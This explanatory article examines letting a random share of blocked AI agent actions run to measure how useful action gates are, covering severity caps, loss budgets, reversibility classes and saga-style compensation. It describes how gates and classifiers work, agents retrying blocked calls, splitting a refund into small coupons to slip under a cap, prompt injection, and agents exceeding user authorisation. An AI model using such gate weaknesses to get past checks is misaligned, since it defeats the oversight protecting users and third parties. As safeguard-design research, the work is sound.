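# Letting some blocked AI agent actions through as a test: caps, reversibility, compensation and disclosure

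## What a pass-through holdout is and why it would be restricted

A pass-through holdout is a proposed test of the safeguards that companies use to block some of an AI agent's actions. The company lets a small random share of the blocked actions run and records what happens. Without such a test, it is hard to know how useful a safeguard is, because an action that never ran has no result to examine. Fraud-detection teams developed the basic method for card payments. The method is harder to apply to agents because their actions can hurt people who have no part in the test, sometimes permanently. Any acceptable version would need limits on which actions may run and a plan for when something goes wrong.

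### Agents, tool calls and action gates

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on making agents choose safer actions, defines an agent as a model that proposes each action based on a history of what it has observed and done. Some actions are only reasoning or a reply to the user. Others are tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out, such as running a command, sending an e-mail or refunding an order. The result of the call becomes the agent's next observation, and the loop repeats.

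An action gate is software that checks each action an agent proposes and lets it run, blocks it or refers it to a person. A flagged action is one that the gate would block under its normal rule. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent, configures the gate and holds the logs.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate of this kind called auto mode. Claude Code used to ask users before running most commands, and they approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were approving requests without reading them. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the actions instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and newer versions start interactive sessions in it on every plan, according to Anthropic's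 current documentation.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. The classifier judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without seeing the agent's commentary or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that engineers removed the commentary so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow an action. They removed the tool output because an attacker can plant instructions there. The classifier in that design first made a quick yes-or-no judgment that leaned towards blocking, then reasoned at length only about the actions it had stopped.

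The default block list in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the product's documentation, has several dozen entries, including sending sensitive data to outside addresses, mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live production systems and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Whether an action is blocked depends largely on what the user asked for. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague and the deletion permanent.

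When the gate blocks an action, the session continues. The agent is told about the block and usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user. The user sees a notification and can manually approve a retry from a list of recent denials. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's March design ended runs with no user to ask at that threshold. Under the documented rules, the blocked action in such runs stays blocked and the agent carries on.

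OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. A reviewing model checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

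### The missing outcome

A count of seven denials in 10,000 actions shows how often the gate blocked an action, but not how much harm that prevented. The count would be the same whether the seven actions would all have been disastrous or all harmless.

Companies sometimes treat denial counts as evidence that a gate works. Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial, and called this "evidence it's doing real work". But a gate that blocked one harmless command in 10% of sessions would produce the same figure.

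For some blocked actions, the outcome is clear from the command itself, so no experiment is needed. Auto mode once stopped an agent at Anthropic from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units into which a computing cluster divides its work. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The branch deletion is less clear, because the record of the block looks the same whether the user meant the branches on the shared server or only the copies on one laptop. The block caused a short delay in the first case, but may have saved other people's work in the second.

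Published error rates do not fill the gap, because they measure detection and not how bad the blocked actions would have been. Anthropic tested its March version on 10,000 real tool calls by employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most blocks can be false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The gate would catch about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes.

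Overrides do reveal some outcomes. Users of Claude Code and Codex can ask to retry a specific denied action, and if it runs, the deployer can see what happens. But these actions are a poor sample because people presumably retry the ones that look safe to them, so the results will make the gate seem more overcautious than it is.

Another option is to run the same tasks with and without a gate in a test environment, where no real people can be harmed. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) did this with five small and mid-sized models on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. Its gate checks each call against a formal policy. The gate stopped 983 calls when it gave the agent only a refusal, and 719 when it also explained which rule the call had broken. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something in the simulated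 business.

Counting every stopped call as a bad action prevented would overstate the total by a factor of 20 or 30, if 33 is close to the true total. Agents often repeated a refused call, so the 983 stopped calls came from 620 distinct actions. Many others were invalid, such as attempts to use tools that belonged to the customer, and would probably have failed without any gate. The gate did make a difference, though nobody could have seen it from the block log alone. A model acting as judge found a policy breach in 9.7% of the runs without the gate and in 5.6% of the runs with the bare refusal. That judge was itself one of the models under test, and Sankar and colleagues treat its verdicts as approximate.

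Paired runs can also show a gate's drawbacks. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers labelled 300 guarded runs of 100 test tasks by comparing them with what the same coding agent did unguarded. In 55 of the runs, the intervention prevented the agent from completing harmless work.

A deployer should probably do these comparisons first, but their tasks and users are stand-ins. The deployer wants to know about the actions its own gate blocks on its own customers' requests, and a benchmark may have a quite different mix.

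### Random release

Payment companies faced the same problem earlier. A cardholder never gets the chance to dispute a blocked charge, so the company cannot tell whether it was fraud. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk posted in 2018, describes how Stripe dealt with this by letting through a small random share of the charges it would have blocked and seeing which turned out to be fraudulent.

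In the agent version of this procedure, the gate would evaluate each action as usual. If it flags an action, a second check determines whether that action is eligible, meaning that it meets every condition for entering the random draw. Ineligible actions stay blocked. For an eligible action, the software draws a random number and runs the action if the number is below the release probability, which is the chance that an eligible flagged action is allowed to run. An action that runs this way is called a released action. The log records the gate's original verdict, the release probability, the result of the draw and, for released actions, what happened afterwards.

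Unlike user overrides, a pass-through holdout randomly selects which eligible blocked actions to release. Nobody picks them for looking safe, so their outcomes can be used to estimate those of all eligible actions, with a margin of error that depends on how many run.

An agent may retry an action after it is blocked. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions. If each try had a separate 2% chance of release, an agent that tried the same action 35 times would have about an even chance of getting through. Manapat saw a similar problem with fraudsters who try a card repeatedly, and advised releasing or blocking a whole payment session together. The equivalent for an agent is one random draw per distinct action, with the first result applied to every repeat.

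No agent developer appears to have published a test of this kind as of December 2026. Anthropic's published evidence on auto mode comes from simulated attacks, a study with paid testers in which no dangerous command ran, and severity grades for real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. OpenAI tracks approval and denial rates, delays and user overrides in live use, but tests safety with synthetic cases and simulated attacks. The pass-through holdout is therefore a proposal based on related practice.

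### Why agents need restrictions

When a fraud team lets a bad charge through, somebody loses money, but the team knows in advance how much can be lost. The card system also has a routine for handling the charge: the cardholder disputes it, and the processor takes the money back from the merchant.

Agent actions often have neither the ceiling nor the routine. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share a system, classifies sending external mail and making a payment as having no reverse "at any cost". It classifies deleting a database as reversible only because the software copies the contents first. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that an agent's permission to use a tool does not settle whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

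The person harmed may also be someone outside the arrangement. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Some flagged actions also come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, so letting one through would mean carrying out the attacker's request.

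A released action also differs from an ordinary miss, where the gate fails to spot a dangerous action and the deployer has no warning. In a pass-through holdout, the deployer's own software has flagged the action, and the deployer has arranged beforehand to let some flagged actions through. A customer who lost money that way would have good reason to be angry, even if the test improved the gate for everyone else.

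Four restrictions might make the practice defensible. Caps limit the severity of any single released action (how bad the outcome is if it goes wrong) and set a loss budget (the most the deployer is prepared to lose on all released actions in a period). A reversibility rule allows only actions that someone can put right within a known undo window, either by restoration, returning everything exactly to its earlier state, or by a compensating action such as a refund. A make-whole commitment obliges the deployer to pay for every loss a released action causes, without proof of fault. Disclosure means telling users in advance that some flagged actions will run.

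Suppose a company has an agent that buys supplies and handles customer-support requests. Each month the gate flags 20,000 of its actions, such as an order from an unfamiliar supplier or a refund larger than the agent's instructions cover. Only the 12,000 that are reversible and worth at most $200 each are eligible for release. A purchase counts as reversible if the supplier will take the goods back and return the money. The company releases each eligible action with a probability of 2%, for an average of 240 a month. The other 11,760 eligible actions stay blocked, as do all 8,000 that were too large or too hard to undo, including those the company has most reason to worry about.

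## Caps on severity and money

The example company releases only actions worth at most $200 each. But a $200 action can sometimes do much more than $200 of harm. To protect people, the cap has to apply to the possible harm, which the company must judge before the action runs.

### What severity measures

An action's severity is different from its price, how likely it is to go wrong and how hard it is to undo. Each action below is high on one of these four measures and low on the other three.

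| Action | High on | Why the other three are low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the payday setting for 5,000 employees | Severity: a mistake leaves 5,000 people without wages on the day they expect them | The change is free and routine, and the company can reverse it and pay the wages late |
| Moving $80,000 between a company's own two accounts | Price | Such transfers rarely fail, and the company still owns the money and can move it back |
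| Choosing a meeting time for twenty people | Probability: somebody will probably have a clash | A clash is a small nuisance, and the organiser can pick another time for free |
| E-mailing a colleague a thank-you note | Irreversibility: nobody can unsend it | The note costs nothing and is very unlikely to hurt anyone |

Published rating scales often mix these measures. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a rubric that gives "likely mild risk" and "possible severe risk" the same score. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' actions on a seven-level scale that puts an irreversible action one level above a reversible one. The weights in *Recursive Governance* (2026) depend on the type of tool, so a $50 wire transfer counts as much as a $5 million one.

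Scales like these may be fine for ranking risks, but they make poor caps. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. Its expected loss is $100, so a $200 cap on expected loss would allow it. If the action went wrong, it would cost twenty times the company's monthly loss budget of $50,000. The cap should apply to severity alone, and reversibility should be a separate condition.

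Some harms have no obvious price. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) puts harms on a common scale that includes four reference outcomes: a ten-minute wait for an online service, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury and a hundred deaths. A deployer could define its cap similarly, for example as nothing worse than losing $200 or waiting ten minutes.

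### Scoring an action before it runs

Before an action runs, the scorer has only the proposed call and its context. It could first work out what the call would do and look up that kind of effect in a table. It would then read the details, such as the amount, recipient and number of records, and check who depends on the thing being changed. Finally, it would write down the worst plausible consequence and compare it with the cap.

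Parts of this procedure already exist. Owiredu-Ashley's program has a table of 24 e-mail, calendar and file tools, ten of which can change something. It checks a message's recipient to see whether the message affects anyone besides the user. OpenAI's reviewing model for Codex assesses an action's likely impact before allowing it, and *AgentDoG2* (2026) prompts a model to explain the likely consequence of a proposed call. A severity cap depends on the worst plausible consequence, so a deployer that borrowed either of the last two methods would have to have the model assess that instead.

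A score that is too high keeps a harmless action blocked and loses the company one observation, while a score that is too low lets an action run that could do more harm than the cap allows. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes an example of the second error in a system that charges each agent action against a fixed budget. When a command to delete a database table came through a general-purpose database tool, the system treated it as an ordinary outside commitment, charged 230 units instead of 1,000, and let it run on a budget of 500. Chen fixed this by making the system read the command inside the call.

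Language models can do some of the scoring. Three models matched Owiredu-Ashley's program on 86% to 97% of 188 runs, and tended to score too high when wrong. But they were grading finished runs, half of which were harmless. All three also gave too low a score to every chain of escalating actions, such as sending a file to an outsider and then deleting it.

Human experts also find severity hard to judge. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), raters assessed medical answers written by models. They agreed moderately on whether an answer was harmful, with a kappa of 0.599 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but less on how severe the harm was, with a kappa of 0.369.

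The scorer sometimes lacks the information needed to identify a harmful action. For example, a $12 lunch order looks harmless if the scorer's input doesn't include the person's food allergy. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on tasks where the harm depends on something about the person concerned. In the tasks about allergies and similar exposures, agents took the harmful action 49% of the time, averaged over ten model configurations.

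Even a fairly accurate scorer would let some dangerous actions into the draw. The example company excludes 8,000 flagged actions each month. If the scorer wrongly passed 1% of them, 80 would enter the draw. At a 2% release probability, one or two of those would run each month, with no reliable limit on the harm they could do.

The company can reduce this risk by using two scorers, taking the higher score and excluding actions with missing information. It can also set limits that do not depend on the scores, such as a payment card that declines anything over $200. If a released action does more harm than its score indicated, the company should stop releasing actions of that kind until it knows why.

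### Why price does not limit harm

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up duplicate travel bookings, and the agent cancels a $40 seat on an airport coach. The coach company refunds the $40. The user finds out at the coach stop, misses the flight and loses a $3,000 holiday.

A permission change can do serious harm without costing any money. An agent that makes a folder visible to anyone with the link may expose thousands of customer records. Someone can restore the old setting in a minute, but that doesn't delete copies strangers have already made.

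Much of what agents do involves no spending. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 e-mail, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The figure was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous requests. A spending limit would stop few, if any, of these actions. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence had removed the agent's e-mail tool, but the agent still passed information to an attacker by inviting the attacker to a calendar event.

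To cap the total harm, the company therefore needs to start with the worst plausible harm from each released action, including harm to people other than the user. Call this *W*. If the company releases *n* actions, the total harm can be no more than the sum of their *W*s. If every *W* is at most *c*, the total is at most *n* × *c*. But if the company cannot put a limit on *W* for one of these actions, it cannot put a limit on the total.

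An action is therefore eligible only if the scorer can state its worst plausible consequence and that consequence is within the cap. If the scorer cannot state one, the action stays blocked, even if it costs little and is unlikely to go wrong.

The word "plausible" is the weak point in this rule, because with enough imagination one could argue that a late delivery of printer paper might make a lawyer miss a court deadline. A reasonable test is whether the harm could follow from facts the company cannot rule out when it scores the action. A company ordering paper for its own office can probably rule out the court deadline, but a travel agent usually cannot rule out that somebody needs the coach. Some cases will still require judgment.

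The company could write down worst cases for a short list of familiar actions and exclude everything else from the test. If it refunds $150 to the card that paid for an order, the worst plausible result is losing $150. Buying $150 of paper from an unfamiliar supplier is riskier, because a fraudulent supplier could reuse the card details. That order would be eligible if the company paid with a single-use card number limited to $200.

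### Four caps and a loss budget

A limit on each action is not enough, because harm can pile up on one person or come from one cause. A deployer needs four caps, shown here with figures for the example company:

- The cap per action limits the worst plausible harm from any one released action, to $200.
- The cap per user limits the combined exposure of one person, to $400 a month. It should cover outsiders whom the actions affect as well as the agent's own users.
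- The cap per incident limits the combined exposure from actions with a common cause, to $1,000.
- The cap per period is the loss budget, which limits the exposure from all released actions, to $50,000 a month.

Exposure here means the most the released actions could cost, which will usually be much more than their actual cost. For example, if one in ten of 240 released actions went wrong and each failure cost the full $200, the loss would be $4,800.

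The loss budget determines how often the company can release an action. With 12,000 eligible actions a month, the highest release probability is:

$50,000 ÷ (12,000 × $200) ≈ 2.08%

At 2%, the 240 releases in an average month could cost at most $48,000, but only if none of them can cost more than $200. A single mis-scored action that did $100,000 of damage would cost twice the budget.

The number of releases will vary from month to month because the draw is random. The budget covers 250 releases at $200 each. If the draws are independent, a 2% release probability would exceed the budget in about one month in four. Lowering the probability to 1.8% would reduce that to about one month in a hundred. The company could also keep the 2% probability and stop releasing actions when the budget runs out.

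Counting each action's own worst plausible harm against the budget would allow more releases. If that harm averaged $80, the same $50,000 would allow a release probability of about 5.2%. The probability can also vary between actions. Manapat recommends releasing fewer payments as the fraud score rises, so that more of the budget goes to payments where the model's prediction is least certain. An agent's deployer could similarly release $20 actions more often than $200 ones.

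### One draw per incident

Each distinct action gets only one draw because agents retry. In Chen's live tests with three models, an agent made on average between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals after its first refusal. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models are more likely to repeat a failed call when the call and its error message are in the record.

If each attempt had its own 2% chance of release, an action attempted ten times would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of running at least once. The company would think it was releasing 2% of these actions when it was releasing about 18%. The released sample would also contain too many actions from agents that keep trying.

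The same problem can affect many users at once. Suppose a malicious web page leads 500 users' agents to propose the same purchase. With separate draws, about ten purchases would run on average, and at least one almost certainly would. With a single draw for the whole incident, there is a 98% chance that none would run. If the draw lets the purchases through, the $1,000 cap limits them to five at $200 each.

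The company therefore needs to recognise actions that belong to the same incident. It could label each incident by the account, the thing being changed and the intended result, leaving out the exact wording of the call. The software would store the result of the draw under that label. For the malicious page, the label would have to identify the page instead of the account.

The company can also limit retries. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permanently blocks a call after a set number of failures and alerts a person. If the draw releases an action, it should run only once for each intended result. Otherwise, an agent that lost its connection while paying a refund might pay it again. Sankar and colleagues' system records an allowed call before it runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while the result is unknown.

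### Small actions that add up

An agent can also get past a cap, intentionally or not, by splitting a large action into small ones. In one of Chen's tests, the system blocked a $500 refund because it would have needed a reserve of 675 units and the budget was 500. But it allowed ten $50 coupons for the same customer, because each was within the $50 limit for small payments and needed no reserve.

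Chen closed the gap by adding up payments to the same customer over a set period and checking the whole group before any were made. With a running total alone, the first few coupons could still go out before the budget ran short. In the example company's test, ten linked refunds of $200 should count as one $2,000 action, which is ineligible.

The total limit of *n* × *c* holds even if a shared cause makes all 240 released actions fail together, as long as each does at most $200 of harm. But some actions do more harm together than separately. Restarting one of a website's 50 servers may affect nobody, but restarting all 50 at once takes the site down. The scorer would have to account for what else is already running, or exclude such actions.

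The company may also fail to spot the shared cause until several actions have run. It should then group them, count their combined exposure against the incident cap and block any remaining actions with the same cause. Cyber insurers face a similar problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that losses in cyber insurance are correlated and records of past incidents are sparse.

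### Stopping automatically

These caps work only if the software checks them before an action runs, because actual losses can take too long to appear. In Manapat's account of card fraud, a cardholder may take two months to dispute a charge. A company that counted only confirmed losses could spend its budget several times over before the first complaints arrived.

When Chen's system approves an action, it deducts a cautious estimate of the possible loss from the budget. It updates the balance in a single step, so two agents cannot spend the same remaining money. If the action turns out well, the system does not return the unused part straight away. The example company could do the same with its user, incident and monthly caps. Any action that would exceed one of these caps would stay blocked.

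Once the monthly budget runs out, the release probability falls to zero and the gate blocks every flagged action until the next month. The log should record when this happens, because the sample will contain no actions from the rest of the month. Releases should also stop if the log or the budget record fails.

### Australia's exposure limits

Australia already uses caps like these for financial experiments. Its financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), lets firms test certain financial and credit services on real customers for up to 24 months without the usual licence. ASIC's current *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox* limits each retail client to committing A$10,000 to certain products and caps the total for all clients and services at A$5 million.

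The A$10,000 limit applies separately to each provider, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2020), so a client of three exempt firms could have A$30,000 at stake. The A$5 million limit covers related companies and past tests, so a firm cannot get a new limit by setting up a subsidiary. If a firm breaches either limit, its exemption ends automatically for every service it is testing.

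The limits count money that clients commit, whether or not they lose it. This makes them easy to check, but they can miss larger harms. Insurance has no individual limit, and only the premiums count towards the A$5 million. If bad advice left a client with the wrong policy and their house burned down, they could lose far more than the premium.

There is little evidence on how well the limits protect people. Firms have to monitor their own limits. The Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) found that firms did not have to report their progress and that ASIC did not track outcomes. ASIC had accepted only 19 of 103 applicants since 2020. Some potential applicants told the reviewers that the uniform limits were too restrictive.

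In September 2026, the Australian government agreed to repeal the rules and let ASIC design a more flexible replacement, according to the Treasury's *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). An agent deployer could adopt the automatic ending without relying on anyone to report a breach, because its gate can check the limits before each release.

### Users with less money

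A fixed dollar cap protects poorer people less. A $200 loss is 1% of monthly income for somebody who earns $20,000 a month, but 10% for somebody who earns $2,000. The second person may also miss a rent payment or pay overdraft fees. Australia's A$10,000 limit has this weakness too, because it is the same for every retail client.

The objection is right about caps on price. A cap on the worst plausible consequence works better because it includes the overdraft fee and the missed rent. A $200 charge to a user's bank account should be ineligible if the company cannot rule those out, since it could do more than $200 of harm. A promise to repay the loss is only a partial remedy, because the rent may be due before the user gets the money back.

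The company could set a lower cap for poorer users, but it would need to know what people earn, and many would reasonably refuse to say. It would also learn less about how the gate treats those users. If the company set a lower cap for everyone, say $20, it would not have to ask about income, but it would exclude many of the actions it wants to study.

The best option is probably to release only actions that put the deployer's own money at risk. The example company could still test customer refunds and its own supply orders. The deployer of a personal shopping agent that pays with users' bank cards could test far fewer actions.

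## What makes an agent action reversible

Caps limit how much harm a released action can do. The reversibility rule adds that someone must be able to put the action right afterwards. The same tool's actions may be reversible in one case and not in another, depending on what somebody saved beforehand, what other people have done since and how soon anyone notices the mistake.

### Restoration and compensation

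Restoration leaves no trace of the original action, while compensation leaves something behind. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through on-screen controls, gives an example of each. Unticking a box on an unsubmitted form is restoration. Sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification is compensation, because the recipient now has two messages instead of none.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

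- Somebody recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The party that acted can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent mistakenly changes a price in an online shop from $50 to $5. The shop's history shows the old price and the agent has permission to set it again, so the first two requirements hold. If a customer buys the item at $5 before the correction, the third fails. An audit log alone meets only the first requirement, because it records the old price but can't be used to restore it.

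### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and have published a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. The protocol is a standard way of connecting agents to other software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
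| R1, restorable | The action meets the three requirements above | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

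A pass-through holdout could release actions in R1 and R2. Those two classes contain 49 of the 203 tools that change anything, or 24%.

Even that share may be too high. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, including every one in R1 and R2, and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six. Sufi agreed with the registry on only one of the 31 tools it lists as restorable, and moved 26 of the 49 tools in R1 and R2 to R3 or R4.

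The review was not independent, since Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the 148 ratings, only approved AI suggestions in batches. Some of the disagreement also comes from an unclear definition. The registry does not count notifications that a system sends automatically when something changes as disclosure, but a stricter reader might. Still, if members of one team can read the same definitions so differently, a deployer should not make an action eligible just because of its label.

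Tool makers' labels are even less useful. The protocol lets makers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no label for an action that can be compensated for. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the makers' labels into their own classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different class from the one in the registry.

### Trying the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some common undo methods work. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file and software then tried to reverse the edit in three ways. All three worked if nobody had changed the file in the meantime.

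The results changed when a colleague had edited a different paragraph after the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the file erased the colleague's work every time. A cautious method, which restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, did nothing and left the problem for a person. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge also left the file unchanged.

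The tests of Git, a program that tracks versions of files, found similar problems. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases. But if the repository was halfway through merging two lines of work, the undo lost the markers that recorded the merge. If a contributor had made a commit after the agent's, the undo removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

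Deleting a newly created database table usually restores the database to its earlier state. But if somebody has added a row to the table in the meantime, the deletion removes that row too. A simple before-and-after comparison would not detect the loss, because the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. A proper check has to confirm both that the agent's change is gone and that other people's later work is still there.

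Changing an existing value caused a different problem because the tool committed the change before it returned, so the database's own rollback command could no longer undo it. The researchers could still restore the old value if they had saved it first. Their reversal applied only if nobody had changed the value since.

These small experiments used invented data and cases the researchers picked to probe particular claims. The experiments show ways an undo can fail but don't estimate how often it fails in real use.

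Any saved copy needed to undo an action has to exist before the action runs. *CoAgent* builds every tool in three parts for this reason. The first saves whatever the undo will need, the second carries out the action, and the third is a script that restores the earlier state. The system deletes the saved material once the agent's session commits its work, so the script can't undo the action after that.

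### Sagas

The idea of a compensating action comes from database research. A database normally locks the records a transaction is using, so nobody else can change them halfway through. This works badly for a transaction that lasts hours. For example, a customer who books several flights and pauses after each one could hold up everyone else who wants a seat.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction finishes and releases its records straight away. In return, the programmer has to supply a compensating transaction for each step. If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and their compensating transactions are C₁, C₂ and so on, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

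T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either every step finishes, or the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order.

Compensating for a step is different from restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, then an agent makes the 101st and a customer makes the 102nd. If the agent's booking must be cancelled, resetting the total to 100 would also drop the customer's reservation from the count. A compensating transaction instead subtracts one, which leaves the correct total of 101.

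Garcia-Molina and Salem recognised that some steps, such as firing a missile, have no compensation. For a letter sent in error, they suggested sending a second letter to explain the problem, and for a cheque, telling the bank to stop payment. They would have preferred not to need such measures, but thought them better in some cases than locking a database for hours.

A compensating transaction can itself fail, perhaps because its code has a bug or needs a file that no longer exists. The saga is then stuck because the system can neither finish nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed keeping a second version of the code as a fallback, or having a programmer fix the fault by hand. A slow repair did little harm in their setting because the stuck saga held no locks. The delay matters much more for a released action, because the time left to undo it shrinks while the programmer works.

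### A trip that falls through

Travel booking is a standard example of a saga, and the engineering article *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* works through a trip with a car, a flight and a hotel. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then finds that no hire car is available. The trip is pointless without a car, so the agent tries to cancel both bookings. The prices in this example are invented.

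| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight, $300 | Cancel the ticket | A $50 cancellation fee |
| Hotel, $180, non-refundable | None: cancelling frees the room but returns no money | A $180 loss |
| Hire car, $90 | None needed, because the booking failed | Perhaps a temporary hold on the traveller's card |

The traveller loses $230. The hotel booking is the step that can't be compensated, and if the agent had tried the car first, the failure would have cost only the $50 fee. The last step of a saga needs no compensating transaction, because nothing after it can fail, so it makes sense to leave the step that is hardest to undo until the end.

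Some of the remaining effects don't appear in the table. The hotel may have turned away another guest while the agent held the room, and nobody can compensate that guest without knowing who they are. If the traveller gets an unclear error message and tries again, the agent may book everything twice.

The hotel booking would fit under the example company's $200 cap but would still be ineligible for the test, because the company could not get the money back.

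### Compensation in agent systems

Several research systems apply these ideas to AI agents. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) prepares compensating actions when it sets up a job and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS, a 2026 system for repairing cloud services, makes repairs in batches and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent lists the other agents' actions, and the system keeps or reverses each batch based on a measure of severity. Both descriptions come from *POLAR* (2026), by Kang, Cho and colleagues, who designed a third system.

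Before an agent's action runs, POLAR looks for a way to undo it. People first write down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and what the reversal would cost. When an agent proposes a call, POLAR uses these entries to assemble a sequence of steps that should undo it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. An exact inverse can score 1, a cancellation with a fee scores somewhat less, and an action with an outside effect scores 0. POLAR refuses any call that has no complete undo sequence or whose sequence scores below 0.80.

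Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It improved average task scores in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of these were on the airline tasks, where the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models usually did worse with POLAR, and so did most models in the shop. The calls blocked most often in the shop were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers often have good reason to request. Kang and colleagues also tried a simplified version of SagaLLM's method, which raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations.

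Refusing more calls, rather than finding ways to undo them, might account for POLAR's whole improvement. In a follow-up test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues left POLAR with no usable reversals, so it refused almost every call that would change something. The score still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. POLAR also never carried out the undo sequences it found, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless. The experiment therefore shows that software can produce a plausible undo plan in advance, but not that the plan works or prevents harm.

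There is better evidence for restoring files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's working folder and conversation as it goes, so that a stuck agent can return to an earlier point. On 82 engineering tasks, two models completed more work with the system than when they carried on from where they were or started again. But it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, which account for much of the potential harm to other people.

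### Four hard cases

Researchers disagree about whether an agent can compensate for a sent e-mail. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies a sent e-mail as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, and *CoAgent* also treats outside mail as unrecoverable.

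Whether a correction can undo a sent message depends largely on what the message said. A correction works well enough if an agent gave a colleague the wrong meeting time, but not if it sent one customer's medical details to another. A gate usually cannot predict how a recipient will use what they read, so the test should treat all sent messages as irreversible. Holding a message in an outbox for ten minutes would delay sending it, but would not make it reversible once sent.

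An agent buys $150 of goods with a user's bank card. The purchase overdraws the account, and the bank charges a $35 fee. The shop later refunds the $150, which compensates for the purchase but not for the fee.

Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if the final result is acceptable. For a pass-through holdout, the person who bears the loss should decide whether the result is acceptable. A deployer that compares only its own payment records would see $150 paid out and $150 returned, and conclude that nothing was wrong.

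Undoing an agent's action can do more harm than the action itself. If an agent misplaces a comma in a file, restoring the earlier version may erase a day of work that a colleague has added since. The deployer should therefore score the severity of an undo before anyone runs it, as with any other action.

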